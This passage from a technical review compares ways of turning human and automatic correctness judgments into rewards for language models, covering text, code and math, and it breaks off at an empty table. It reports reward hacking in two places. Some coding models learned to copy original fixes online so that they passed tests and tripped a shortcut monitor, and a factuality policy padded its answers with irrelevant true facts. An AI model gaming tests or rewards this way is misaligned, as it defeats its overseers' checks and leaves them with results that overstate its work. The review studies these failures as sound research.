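The policy trained on error labels had rewards throughout its answers, while the preference-trained policy had one reward at the end. A separate experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that this alone can matter a great deal. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using the same toxicity classifier in two ways. One policy received a single reward after the whole text, equal to 1 minus its toxicity. The other received a reward after each sentence:

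reward for sentence j = toxicity of the first j − 1 sentences − toxicity of the first j sentences

These rewards add up to the toxicity of the empty text minus the toxicity of the whole text, because the intermediate terms cancel. The two policies therefore had the same total reward apart from a constant. Yet the toxicity score fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards. The classifier was trained on the same labels in both cases, but the researchers tuned the training settings separately for each policy, so the timing of the rewards was not quite the only difference.

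The question-answering experiment had no such control. It did not include a run that added up the error-label rewards and gave the total at the end of the answer, or one that trained separate reward models on preferences about relevance, factuality and completeness. Without these runs, nobody can tell how much of the advantage came from judging correctness, from locating the errors, or from separating the three kinds of error.

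The error labels also went beyond verdicts of right or wrong, because the completeness reward came from pairs built from corrected answers that workers had written. In the film-question experiment of 2016, a model learned considerably more from scripted corrections than from such verdicts. The error-label run also had reward weights to tune, unlike the preference run. T5-large is far smaller than the models developers train in 2026, so the size of the advantage may not carry over.

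Finer labels do not always make a better reward model. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested them on about 5,000 computer-generated images, each rated for overall quality by nine people. A reward model trained directly on the overall ratings needed fewer labels and predicted people's ratings of new images better than one that first predicted separate attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the nouns in the prompt. The attribute labels came from another model, not people, so their quality may explain the result. In a controlled test, where the researchers knew which attributes determined the target score, the finer labels could help.

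### Sentence labels on search answers

A later study at Tencent varied the size of the labelled unit but kept the underlying judgments the same. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) had human annotators label 93,322 sentences from 8,648 answers to search queries. Annotators first marked whether the supporting documents backed each sentence. A different annotator, who could search the web, then marked whether the sentence was correct and wrote a short reason.

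The two verdicts can differ, because a document may be out of date or easy to misread. In an example from Ma and colleagues, an answer states that George Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949. The supporting document gives 1949 as the year of publication, but Orwell wrote the book in 1948.

Ma and colleagues trained reward models on three kinds of data: one score per answer, one label per sentence, and sentence labels preceded by the verdict on whether the sentence was supported and the written reason. They scored the models by F1, which here balances errors caught against false alarms.

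| Reward model trained on | F1 on incorrect sentences | Worst answer identified |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 0.256 | 32% |
| One label per sentence | 0.319 | 35% |
| Support, reason, then label | 0.338 | 36% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 0.345 | 37% |

F1 puts the answer-level model at a disadvantage because that model has to give every sentence in an answer the same score. Identifying the worst of about four answers is a fairer test, and sentence labels helped by only two or three points on it. None of these models is reliable. About 12% of the test sentences were incorrect, so calling every sentence incorrect would give an F1 of 0.22. Picking one of the four or so answers at random would find the worst one about 25% of the time.

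The researchers then used the best reward model to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a much larger policy than T5-large. They compared the correctness reward with a preference reward and with a weighted sum of the two. GPT-4.1 judged the answers to 94 difficult search queries and to 100 questions from CRUD, a public Chinese dataset.

| Reward | Fully correct, search queries (of 94) | Fully correct, CRUD (of 100) | Judged more and less useful than the start, search queries |
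|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 48 | 66 | |
| Preference | 53 | 76 | 34 and 28 |
| Correctness | 50 | 84 | 33 and 27 |
| Both | 59 | 86 | 43 and 20 |

Combining the two rewards worked best on both sets, but neither reward alone clearly beat the other. On CRUD, the correctness reward produced more answers that were fully correct, but its average share of correct sentences was 0.895, below both the 0.918 for preferences and the 0.908 at the start. With fewer than 100 search queries, a difference between 50 and 53 means little.

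In addition, the preference reward came from a prompted language model, not from people. This model compared each new answer with one that the correctness model had rated perfect, so the preference reward already contained some information about correctness. The experiment is better evidence for combining the two signals than for choosing between them.

### Fact-checking by search engine

Many of the factuality rewards published in 2025 and 2026 use no new human labels. A common method is to have a language model split an answer into separate claims, search for evidence on each and decide whether the evidence supports it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used one such system, VeriScore, to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO. The original version of VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training, so they rebuilt it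 to take less than five seconds. Their full reward is

R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · [answer judged better than the original model's]

where T is the number of claims, F is the number that the evidence supports, and the bracket is 1 or 0 according to a language model's verdict. The extra 1 in T + 1 prevents division by zero, but it also discourages very short answers. A single supported claim earns 0.5, while nine supported claims out of ten earn 0.82.

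Six test sets produced these averages:

| Reward terms | Supported share of claims | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and comparison | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward with the best factuality scores produced the least helpful answers. The policy had learned to add true statements that didn't answer the question. The weights in the 2023 study had similarly rewarded padding. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the policy described him as an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Adding a preference comparison to the reward largely solved the problem but lowered factual precision by 1.6 points.

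Chen and colleagues also turned the VeriScore results into preference pairs and trained on them with direct preference optimization. The supported share was nearly the same, at 67.8%, but judges preferred these answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. The GRPO run included the comparison term in its reward and used fresh answers throughout training, so this result does not show that pairs are the worse format.

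The judges here were also language models, since the study had no human evaluation. The researchers cite a cost of about $4 to have people check one long answer, so checking the roughly 16,000 answers sampled during training would have cost about $64,000. They used different judges for training and testing, but both checked claims against search results by the same method. If that method regularly accepts a certain kind of false claim, training will encourage such claims and the test will miss them.

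Other automatic rewards check answers differently. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) treats the VeriScore reward as one of two representative approaches, the other being a right-or-wrong reward that also relies on retrieved evidence. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training by preparing a checklist of facts for each question and adding a reward model for truthfulness. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro finds factual claims and checks them on the web. Small classifiers learn to predict its verdicts from the policy's internal activations, and their predictions supply the reward. They read activations from a frozen copy of the policy, so training cannot raise the reward merely by changing the activations.

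Rewarding a model only for its final answer can make its reasoning worse. In *GRACE* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained with a reward for correct answers to questions about supplied documents. Its answers improved, but the share of its reasoning that the documents supported, as scored by a language model, fell from 67.7 to 63.6 out of 100. Adding a reward for each supported step improved both the answers and the support for the reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports the same problem with answer-only rewards. A later section covers similar questions about steps in mathematics.

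### Human labels behind the automatic checkers

Human sentence labels are still used in 2026, though often indirectly. *HARPO* (2026) used RAGTruth, a public dataset of model answers in which people marked unsupported spans, to train its reward model to detect unsupported statements. It tested the reward model by comparing the spans the model flagged with those people had marked. One labelling project can thus supply training data for many later reward models, but its labels cover answers from older models, whose mistakes may differ from those of the policy being trained.

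*LEMON* (2026), a study of error detection, describes one way to keep such data current. A language model labelled answers from three newer models under RAGTruth's rules, and an audit of 90 answers containing 220 flagged spans found the labels accurate enough for training. This method takes far less labour than marking every answer by hand, but 90 answers across three models and several tasks are too few to reveal rare mistakes.

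People also supply the labels for testing automatic checkers. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators decided whether each sentence was supported by the source, contradicted by it, not mentioned in it, or supplementary. In one round, two people judged each sentence, or up to six if the first two disagreed. In another, the Dawid–Skene model identified unreliable workers to remove, and three people judged each item. A majority vote settled the labels. The long source documents probably made the task unusually hard for people, so when a checker disagrees with the majority on such a sentence, the checker may be right.

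## Lines of code marked correct or wrong

In *Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation*, Wong and Tan (2025) had students mark the lines of model-written programs as correct or wrong. A formula turned the students' combined marks directly into a reward. Wu and colleagues, who worked on long answers, had instead trained classifiers on people's error labels and used the classifiers' predictions as the reward. Wong and Tan call their method cRLHF and present it as a replacement for preference rankings and the reward model trained on them.

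### From marks to a reward

The method has six steps:

1. The model writes several programs for a programming problem.
2. Every annotator reviews every program and labels each line +1 (correct) or −1 (wrong).
3. For each line, a formula adds up the labels, each weighted by the log-odds that its annotator is right. This is the reliability-weighted vote from the section on combining labels, with even starting odds. The sigmoid of the sum is the probability that the line is correct.
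4. A line counts as correct if that probability is above 0.5.
5. The reward is the number of correct lines divided by the number of all lines.
6. PPO trains the model on this reward. The annotators' reliabilities also change as they work, first on gold questions and then according to the combined verdicts.

Suppose annotators A, B and C, with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, review a function that should return the largest number in a list. Their weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41.

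| Line | A | B | C | Weighted sum | Probability correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `def largest(numbers):` | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3.45 | 0.97 |
| `best = 0` | −1 | +1 | +1 | −0.94 | 0.28 |
| `for n in numbers:` | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3.45 | 0.97 |
| `if n > best: best = n` | +1 | +1 | −1 | 2.64 | 0.93 |
| `return best` | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3.45 | 0.97 |

The second line is a bug because it makes the function return 0 for a list of negative numbers. Only A noticed it, but A's weight exceeds B's and C's combined, so the line counts as wrong. C mistakenly objected to the fourth line, which still counts as correct. Four of the five lines count as correct, so the reward is 0.8. A majority vote would have approved every line and given a reward of 1.

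The result in this example depends on the even starting odds. Most lines in a competent model's programs are correct, but if the formula reflected this by starting from a probability of 0.9, the second line would come out at 0.78 and the bug would pass. Even odds give a lone objection more influence, whether or not it is justified.

### How annotators gain and lose weight

After each judgment, the method adjusts the annotator's reliability p_i:

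new log-odds of p_i = old log-odds of p_i + λ · μ · log [ p̄ / (1 − p̄) ]

Here μ is +1 if the annotator's label matched the accepted answer and −1 otherwise, p̄ is the certainty that the accepted answer is right, and λ is the step size, which Wong and Tan set to 1.

Wong and Tan set p̄ to 1 for gold questions, which makes the last term infinite. One right answer would raise an annotator's reliability to 1 and let that person overrule everyone else. One wrong answer would lower it to 0, and one of each would leave it undefined. A working version therefore needs to cap p̄ below 1. Wong and Tan give no cap, although they mention setting p̄ empirically.

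Even with a cap, the update can overestimate an annotator's reliability, because it depends on how many more right answers than wrong ones they have given, not on the share that were right. With p̄ capped at 0.6 and a starting reliability of 0.5, an annotator who gets 13 of 19 gold questions right (68%) ends at 0.94. Anyone who is right more than half the time will approach 1 given enough questions.

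After the gold questions, the combined verdict serves as the accepted answer, with its probability as p̄. Annotators' labels help produce that verdict, so they are partly graded on agreement with themselves. If the update applies to every line, as the definition of μ implies, each unanimous line in the example adds 3.45 to everyone's log-odds. By the end of the program, C's reliability has risen from 0.6 to 0.999, even though C was wrong about two of the five lines. The weights of A, B and C are then 16.1, 12.9 and 7.2, so B and C together outweigh A. If A alone spotted a bug in the next program, B and C would overrule A, even though A was right about every line in this one.

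Wong and Tan acknowledge that sequential updates can drift. They outline an alternative that fits all the weights at once by logistic regression, with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values that pushes the least useful annotators' weights to zero. They report no separate results for it.

### Partial credit for broken programs

If the reward is the fraction of lines marked correct, a ten-line program with one fatal line earns 0.9, although it may never produce a right answer. PPO makes such a program more likely if its reward is above the baseline. If the model's programs for a problem average 0.8, for example, the broken one has an advantage of +0.1. Adding ten harmless lines would raise its reward to 0.95.

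Some bugs have no wrong line to mark. If a function crashes because the model left out a check for an empty list, every line it did write may be correct. The form that Lawrence and Riezler used for database queries also had no way to mark something as missing.

Annotators can also agree that a program is broken but disagree about where. Suppose three annotators, each with a reliability of 0.7, all see that two parts of a program don't fit together, but each blames a different line. Each blamed line has two votes in its favour and one against, so it has a 0.7 probability of being correct and passes. The program earns a reward of 1, although all three annotators know that it fails. Asking them whether the whole program works would have avoided this.

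Partial credit helps when a model is weak. If all its programs fail their tests, a pass-or-fail reward gives them the same score, but a reward based on the share of correct lines still scores a nearly correct program above nonsense. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) provides some indirect support. In its experiments on diffusion code models, which refine a whole program over several passes, rewards that did not require running the code made training more stable than test results did. Static checking, in which a tool inspects the code, was the more reliable of these rewards on harder problems.

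The method also discards the location of each error. Annotators mark which lines are wrong, but PPO receives only one number for the whole program. Wu and colleagues gave a reward after each sentence, and a developer could give one after each line of code.

### Seventeen models before and after training

Wong and Tan assigned the marking as coursework to ten students, whose skill ranged from beginner to expert. For each model, the students judged programs for 15 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The first 19 questions were gold questions. The students marked the lines with errors, so an unmarked line presumably counted as correct, as did a program with no marked lines.

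Wong and Tan give the number of programs per problem as 10 in one place and 4 in another, which would make 150 or 60 programs per model. Both totals are tiny for reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million sampled outputs.

The 17 models were openly available code models with between 160 million and 15 billion parameters. Wong and Tan trained each one on the marks for its own programs, then tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems with unit tests. They measured success by Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests for a problem. With n samples, of which c pass, the estimate is

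Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They drew 100 samples for each problem. If five of them pass, Pass@1 is 0.05, Pass@10 is 0.42 and Pass@100 is 1.

| Test | Mean gain reported, in percentage points | Models that improved | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Pass@1 | 0.2 | 8 | 3 |
| HumanEval, Pass@10 | 0.3 | 12 | 5 |
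| HumanEval, Pass@100 | 1.2 | 10 | 2 |
| MBPP, Pass@1 | 0.2 | 9 | 3 |
| MBPP, Pass@10 | 0.6 | 11 | 3 |
| MBPP, Pass@100 | 0.6 | 12 | 4 |

The counts come from the individual scores, though Wong and Tan count 10 improvements in each of the last two rows. The individual scores also give slightly smaller mean gains at Pass@100, 1.1 points on HumanEval and 0.5 on MBPP.

Pass@1 matters most to someone who asks for one program, and on HumanEval it rose for only 8 of the 17 models and fell for 3. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The corresponding figure for Pass@100, which rose for 10 models and fell for 2, is about 4%, but that is the most favourable result of six measures.

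A few models account for much of the gain. On HumanEval, StarCoder2-3B rose by 6.7 points at Pass@100, more than a third of the total gain across all 17 models, while its Pass@1 fell by 0.8 points. Training may have made its programs more varied without making them more accurate. On MBPP, CodeGen2.5-7B and InCoder-6B gained 5.2 and 4.4 points at Pass@100, and the other 15 models lost 0.1 points on average.

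Wong and Tan report no repeated runs or confidence intervals. Each test samples programs at random, so an unchanged model would score differently the second time. If 20 of HumanEval's 164 problems were toss-ups at Pass@100, two tests of the same model would typically differ by about 2 points. Wong and Tan tried to rule out random variation by averaging the results within groups of similarly sized models. Those averages show whether the gains depend on size, but not how much a score varies between runs.

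Even if the gain is real, it might not come from the students' judgments, because Wong and Tan did not run a control with shuffled marks like the one in the eBay study. They also don't report the students' accuracy or the results of training on a perfect version of the reward, although they could have obtained both because they had the correct answers for the judged programs in advance.

### The missing preference baseline

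Wong and Tan compared each trained model only with its untrained version. They neither asked the students to rank the same programs nor trained a model on preferences, so the experiment can't show whether marking lines works better than ranking programs, even though the method's main purpose is to replace ranking.

Earlier preference-based work does not fill this gap. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tested how Anthropic's preference training affected code models, but the crowd workers' comparisons included hardly any code. The original code model, prompted with a few examples, scored slightly higher on HumanEval than the preference-trained model.

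Wong and Tan list the small amount of feedback as a significant limitation, along with the students' errors and the difficulty of finding enough skilled annotators. PPO also requires models with a value function and a lot of computing power. They argue that the method spreads the work over many people, combines their opinions transparently and needs no reward model. They consider the gains significant for such a small experiment, but they report no significance test. *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025), a survey, likewise credits the method with significant improvements in models of different sizes. The published scores support only the weaker claim that training on the marks did little harm and may have helped some models.

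The judges were students doing coursework. They knew more about programming than most crowd workers and had a grade at stake, so the results are weak evidence of how an open crowd would perform.

### What unit tests already provide

For many programming tasks, unit tests can supply the reward without human judgments. The survey describes reinforcement learning from execution feedback, for example, in which a model writes code and is trained with PPO on the test results. *ACECode* (2024) describes a reward for both correctness and speed that comes from running the code, so it needs neither human labels nor a reward model. Test-based rewards are a more serious competitor to cRLHF than preference training is because, like cRLHF, they score correctness directly, and they cost much less.

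For larger programs, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team builds such rewards from code changes on GitHub. The tests for each task must fail on the original, faulty code and pass with the developers' fix. Passing both checks shows that the tests detect the bug, but not that they reject every bad repair.

The `largest` function would pass any set of tests that used only positive numbers, and real tests have similar gaps. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a bug in the Python package seaborn that involved missing values in two inputs. The test covered only the case where both inputs had missing values, so an incorrect repair passed. Such cases are common enough to affect benchmark scores. According to *Probe to Generate* (2026), several recent studies found that a substantial fraction of the accepted repairs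 on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software bugs, behave incorrectly.

Tests can also reject good code. The Qwen Team found tests that required a spelling mistake in the output, and tests unrelated to the task as described. Judging the tests instead of the programs is one efficient use of human verdicts, because a single verdict that a test is faulty corrects the reward for every program it would have scored. The Qwen Team used human labels of this kind to evaluate a language model that screens tasks. At its best, the model reached an F1 of 81 out of 100 in judging whether the tests matched the instructions.

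Training can teach a model to exploit whatever the tests don't check. During reinforcement learning, some of the Qwen Team's models learned to look up the original repair online. After training without safeguards, 29% of attempts on three benchmarks passed the tests but triggered a monitor for such shortcuts. Penalising the shortcuts during training reduced this to 0.6%, and the share of attempts that passed without triggering the monitor rose from 40% to 61%. Marking each line correct or wrong would not have caught these cases, because a copied repair can be correct in every line.

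### Where programmers' verdicts could help

Human judgment is most useful where nobody can write or run adequate tests. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, note that some code is incomplete, or needs particular hardware and software versions to run. Tests also miss much of what makes a web page good. The Qwen Team saw people favour web pages that looked impressive but didn't work, and a detailed list of criteria reduced this tendency. This is a reason to ask about correctness separately from preference.

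However, people seem to judge code best on correctness, which tests already check well. Liu and colleagues had 18 developers choose between a correct program and a wrong one, and between programs that differed in speed or security. Three developers judged each pair. The developers tended to be more accurate than language models on correctness, but not on speed or security. They failed to settle 15% to 40% of the pairs, depending on the criterion, even though each pair took 23 minutes of their combined time. They judged correctness fastest, at about seven minutes per developer for each pair. They were also most confident about correctness, partly because they could test the programs by hand.

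People are also better at approving right code than at catching wrong code. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers whether short assertions correctly described what a function returns. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident about both, and there was no evidence that experience improved their accuracy. Checking an assertion requires reasoning similar to that needed to check an ordinary line of code.

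With these rates, cRLHF's single reliability figure would be misleading. If half the assertions are correct, a programmer's overall accuracy is about 61%, so the formula multiplies the odds in favor of either verdict by 1.6. The actual rates give a factor of 1.4 for "correct" and 1.9 for "wrong". With ten such programmers, the Dawid–Skene model, which uses two rates per person, would accept an assertion only if at least seven approved it, whereas cRLHF would accept it with six. The Dawid–Skene model would suit this task better than Wong and Tan's formula, but it would not help with errors that nearly everyone misses, such as one incorrect assertion that only 10% of the programmers caught.

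Wong and Tan suggest collecting more feedback by asking language models to judge the code. However, in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), all the judge models underestimated the correctness of human-written code, and some rejected correct programs because they misunderstood what individual statements did.

### Engineers' replies as verdicts

Later work has collected human verdicts on code on a much larger scale, without asking anyone to mark lines. The Qwen Team used conversations between the company's senior software engineers and a coding assistant. When an engineer replies "no, revert it", the reply is a verdict on the assistant's previous turn. A language model used the replies to label 535,737 turns as positive, negative or neutral. Excluding the opening turns, 77% were neutral, 20% negative and only 3.5% positive, because satisfied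 engineers usually just move on to the next request.

These labels cover more than correctness. Faulty execution accounted for 57% of the negative labels and misunderstanding the request for another 21%. Unlike the students marking LeetCode solutions, the engineers had requested the code themselves and could see whether it did what they wanted.

The Qwen Team trained on the labels with a method called Span-KTO, which needs no pairs of answers. For each positive or negative turn, let r be the log of the ratio between its probability under the current model and under the original one, and let z be a running average of r. Leaving out constant weights, training minimises

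−sigmoid( β(r − z) ) for a positive turn

−sigmoid( −β(r − z) ) for a negative turn

where β sets the strength of the effect. This makes approved turns more probable and rejected turns less probable, relative to the average. The model simply imitates the neutral turns.

| Training on the same conversations | Problems solved, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Imitating every turn, ignoring the labels | 54.2% |
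| Imitating approved turns slightly more and rejected ones slightly less | about 55% |
| Span-KTO | 59.8% |

The first run used the same conversations without the labels, so this comparison is better evidence than cRLHF's before-and-after scores that human verdicts can improve a code model. On an internal benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Rejected turns were still useful as examples. When the Qwen Team left them out of the imitation training, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. The gain from Span-KTO therefore seems to come from teaching the model what to avoid rather than from removing bad examples.

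The experiment had no baseline trained on preference comparisons. The engineers were expert users rather than a crowd, and another model interpreted their replies to produce the verdicts used in training. SWE-bench Verified scores repairs with unit tests, some of which accept incorrect repairs, so some of the extra problems counted as solved may not actually be solved.

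## Steps of mathematical solutions marked correct or wrong

In the largest collections of human correctness judgments on reasoning, people marked the steps of model-written solutions to math problems. The judges were paid contractors who had passed a screening test, not an open crowd. A program can check most of these solutions more cheaply by comparing the final answer with an answer key, so researchers have mostly compared step labels with that check. None of the main studies included a preference baseline.

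### The first mistake in grade-school problems

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Annotators saw a problem, its reference solution and a solution written by a 70-billion-parameter model. They marked the first step in the model's solution with a "major mistake", meaning a step that stated something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. This one mark labeled the whole solution, because every step before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect.

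Of 91 candidates, 21 passed the qualification test, which required them to judge at least three of four solutions correctly. A fifth of the training problems had two annotators each, and the researchers dropped four people who agreed with others less than 75% of the time. This left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. The researchers also asked annotators to correct each mistaken step, but found that task hard to explain and agreement on it hard to measure.

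The remaining annotators agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. A later round covered only solutions with the right final answer, where mistakes are much harder to spot. In that round they agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole solution was correct, but the kappa was only 0.34, which implies that they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance.

The researchers trained an outcome reward model on 96 solutions per problem, labeled by checking the final answer. They started the step reward model from the trained outcome model because 1,560 solutions were too few to train it on their own. After each step, the step reward model predicts whether all the steps so far are correct, so its last prediction applies to the whole solution.

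They used the reward models to choose final answers and to do reinforcement learning. To choose an answer, they sampled 96 solutions for each problem, added up the scores of those with the same final answer, and took the answer with the highest total. For reinforcement learning they used expert iteration, which alternates between searching for good solutions and training the model to imitate them. With the step reward model, the search sampled 96 candidates for each step, kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there.

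The table gives the share of test problems with a wrong final answer. The rows differ in how the model was trained, and the columns differ in how the final answer was chosen.

| Training of the model that writes solutions | Single solution | Majority vote of 96 | Reward model chooses among 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human-written solutions | 41.1% | 22.3% | 14.1% |
| Plus reinforcement learning on final answers | 35.0% | 20.2% | 14.2% |
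| Plus reinforcement learning on the outcome reward model | 31.2% | 17.8% | 12.7% |
| Plus reinforcement learning on the step reward model | 34.4% | 17.6% | 12.9% |

The single-solution column shows the effect of reinforcement learning alone. There, the step reward model did little better than the plain answer check and worse than the outcome reward model. Choosing among 96 solutions reduced errors far more than any of the training did. The imitation-trained model had similar error rates with either reward model, 14.1% with the step model and 14.8% with the outcome model.

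Step labels might still improve the reasoning behind right answers. With majority voting, 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's right answers included a faulty step. The share fell to 4.4% when the outcome model chose the answers and 3.5% when the step model did. The gap between those two figures is too small to mean much, since the 3.5% would be 0.5% if both annotators had to object to a step and 6.5% if only one did.

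The outcome model did so well because it had learned to judge steps without step labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in fields where bad reasoning often leads to an acceptable result.

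The researchers also used the scores to withhold the lowest-scoring 30% of answers, which cut the error rate from 14.1% for all answers to 2.7% for the rest. This requires scores that are comparable across problems, which Bradley–Terry scores are not.

### PRM800K

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 80 times as many labels at OpenAI, on a harder set of problems called MATH. Their labelers gave each step one of three labels:

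- positive, if it was correct, easy to verify and made progress
- neutral, if it was correct and easy to verify but made no progress
- negative in all other cases

These labels cover slightly more than correctness, since a true step that skips a difficult calculation can count as negative. Labelers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution; seeing one might have biased them toward one method. For most of the project, labelers stopped at the first negative step in a solution.

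Candidates first labeled 30 solutions for which the researchers had marked the acceptable answers, and had to match those answers at least 75% of the time. The researchers mixed 10 to 20 more such problems into each round. They used the results to remove labelers whose work got worse and to write guidance on common mistakes. The published dataset, PRM800K, contains 1,085,590 labels. Without the quality-control items and unfinished work, about 800,000 labels remain, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

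The researchers deliberately chose mostly wrong solutions. They looked for ones that their current reward model rated highly but whose final answer was incorrect, because each of those had to contain a mistake the model had missed. In a later simulation, this selection method made labels about 2.6 times as useful as labels on random solutions. The method needs an answer key, so it would not work for problems without one.

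### From step scores to a solution score

The reward model reads a solution and predicts the label at the end of each step. Training uses the same kind of loss as a classifier of whole answers, but applies it at every labeled step. The score of a solution with K steps is the product of the step scores:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K

Because labeling stops at the first mistake, p₃ is the probability that the third step is right *given that the first two are*. If the model estimates these probabilities accurately, their product is the probability that every step is right, even if mistakes aren't independent.

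If one solution has three steps that score 0.99, 0.75 and 0.99, and another has twenty steps that each score 0.98, the products are 0.74 and 0.67, so the short solution ranks higher despite its doubtful second step. Ranking by the lowest step score would instead favor the long solution, by 0.98 to 0.75. The choice of rule made little difference in practice. With neutral steps counted as positive, choosing solutions by product gave a right answer for 78.2% of test problems, and choosing by lowest score gave one for 77.6%.

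### Step labels against final-answer labels

The 78.2% comes from choosing among 1,860 sampled solutions for each of 500 test problems. Lightman and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, so their results show how well the reward model recognises good solutions, not what a policy would learn from it.

An outcome reward model trained on final-answer checks did only slightly better than majority voting. The step reward model clearly beat both, and its lead grew with the number of samples. In another test, with 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams and 100 solutions for each, the step model chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

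The two reward models had learned from different solutions, however. The outcome model had about ten times as many, sampled at random, while the step model had mostly hard cases. For a fairer comparison, the researchers used the large step model in place of human labelers and trained smaller reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

1. the large model's verdict on each step up to the first mistake
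2. its verdict on the whole solution, which passed only if every step did
3. a check of the final answer

Verdicts on each step worked best, followed by a single verdict on the whole solution, and then a check of the final answer alone. Step verdicts did better than whole-solution verdicts because they show where the mistake is. The final-answer check did worst largely because it accepts solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

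This is the best evidence that step labels are better than final-answer labels for choosing among solutions, but a model produced all of the labels. A smaller model may learn that model's labels more easily than labels from many people with different habits. Lightman and colleagues argue that the result is compatible with the near-tie on grade-school problems, because a few step labels also worked about as well as many outcome labels in their simulation.

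### Reinforcement learning with PRM800K

Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, used PRM800K to train a language model by reinforcement learning, which Lightman and colleagues had not done. They first trained two small reward models on the same human labels, one to judge each step and the other to predict whether a solution contained any wrong step. They then used PPO to train OPT-1.3B, a small language model, with each reward.

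The whole-solution reward raised accuracy on MATH by a relative 18% but lowered it on GSM8K. Pan and colleagues also tried four ways of combining the step scores into a reward. The best raised accuracy on GSM8K by a relative 33%, but all four lowered accuracy on MATH.

The rule that did best on GSM8K used the highest step score as the reward for the whole solution. A solution with one obviously correct step and nine wrong ones can get the maximum reward under this rule, so it is doubtful that the gain came from sounder reasoning. The policy was also very weak. When trained on problems from only one of the two sets, it solved between 0.5% and 2.6% of the test problems. The main runs did better, but when a policy solves so few problems to begin with, a large relative gain may amount to only a few more.

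Pan and colleagues gave a single reward at the end even when they had scored every step. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether step labels would help more if they were used to reward each step separately, as sentence labels may have done when used to reward individual sentences in long answers.

### Sampled continuations instead of labelers

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) soon offered a cheaper alternative to human step labels. It labeled a step by having a model finish the solution from that point eight times and checking the final answers. The "soft" label is the fraction of those answers that are correct, such as 3/8, and the "hard" label is 1 if any are correct and 0 if none are. Wang, Li and colleagues labeled about 440,000 solutions this way, relying on human work only for the answer keys.

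When the Math-Shepherd reward model chose among 256 solutions per problem from a 67-billion-parameter model, it picked a correct one for 47.0% of MATH problems, compared with 45.3% for an outcome reward model and 45.4% for majority voting. In reinforcement learning, PPO with a reward after each step raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with an outcome reward reached 81.8% and 31.3%. The two PPO runs differed in both their labels and the timing of their rewards, so either could explain the higher accuracy with step rewards.

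A continuation tests whether the model can still reach the answer after a step, not whether the step is right. If the model has a 10% chance of repairing a wrong step, at least one of eight continuations succeeds 57% of the time, and the step gets a hard label of 1. If the step is right but the remaining problem is so hard that each continuation has a 5% chance of succeeding, all eight fail 66% of the time, and the step gets a 0. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the first error and proposes judging a step by its success rate relative to the rate from the start of the solution. It sets the cut-off using steps that human experts had labeled.

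### Human labels, model judges and sampling compared

The most direct comparison comes from Alibaba's Qwen Team. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on PRM800K, on labels from sampled continuations, and on labels from a prompted language model that judged each step. They tested how well each reward model found the first mistake in a solution, using F1, which here balances accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on flawless ones.

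| Source of step labels | Training examples | F1, average of four sets | F1, GSM8K (easiest) | F1, Omni-MATH (hardest) | Right answer chosen from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
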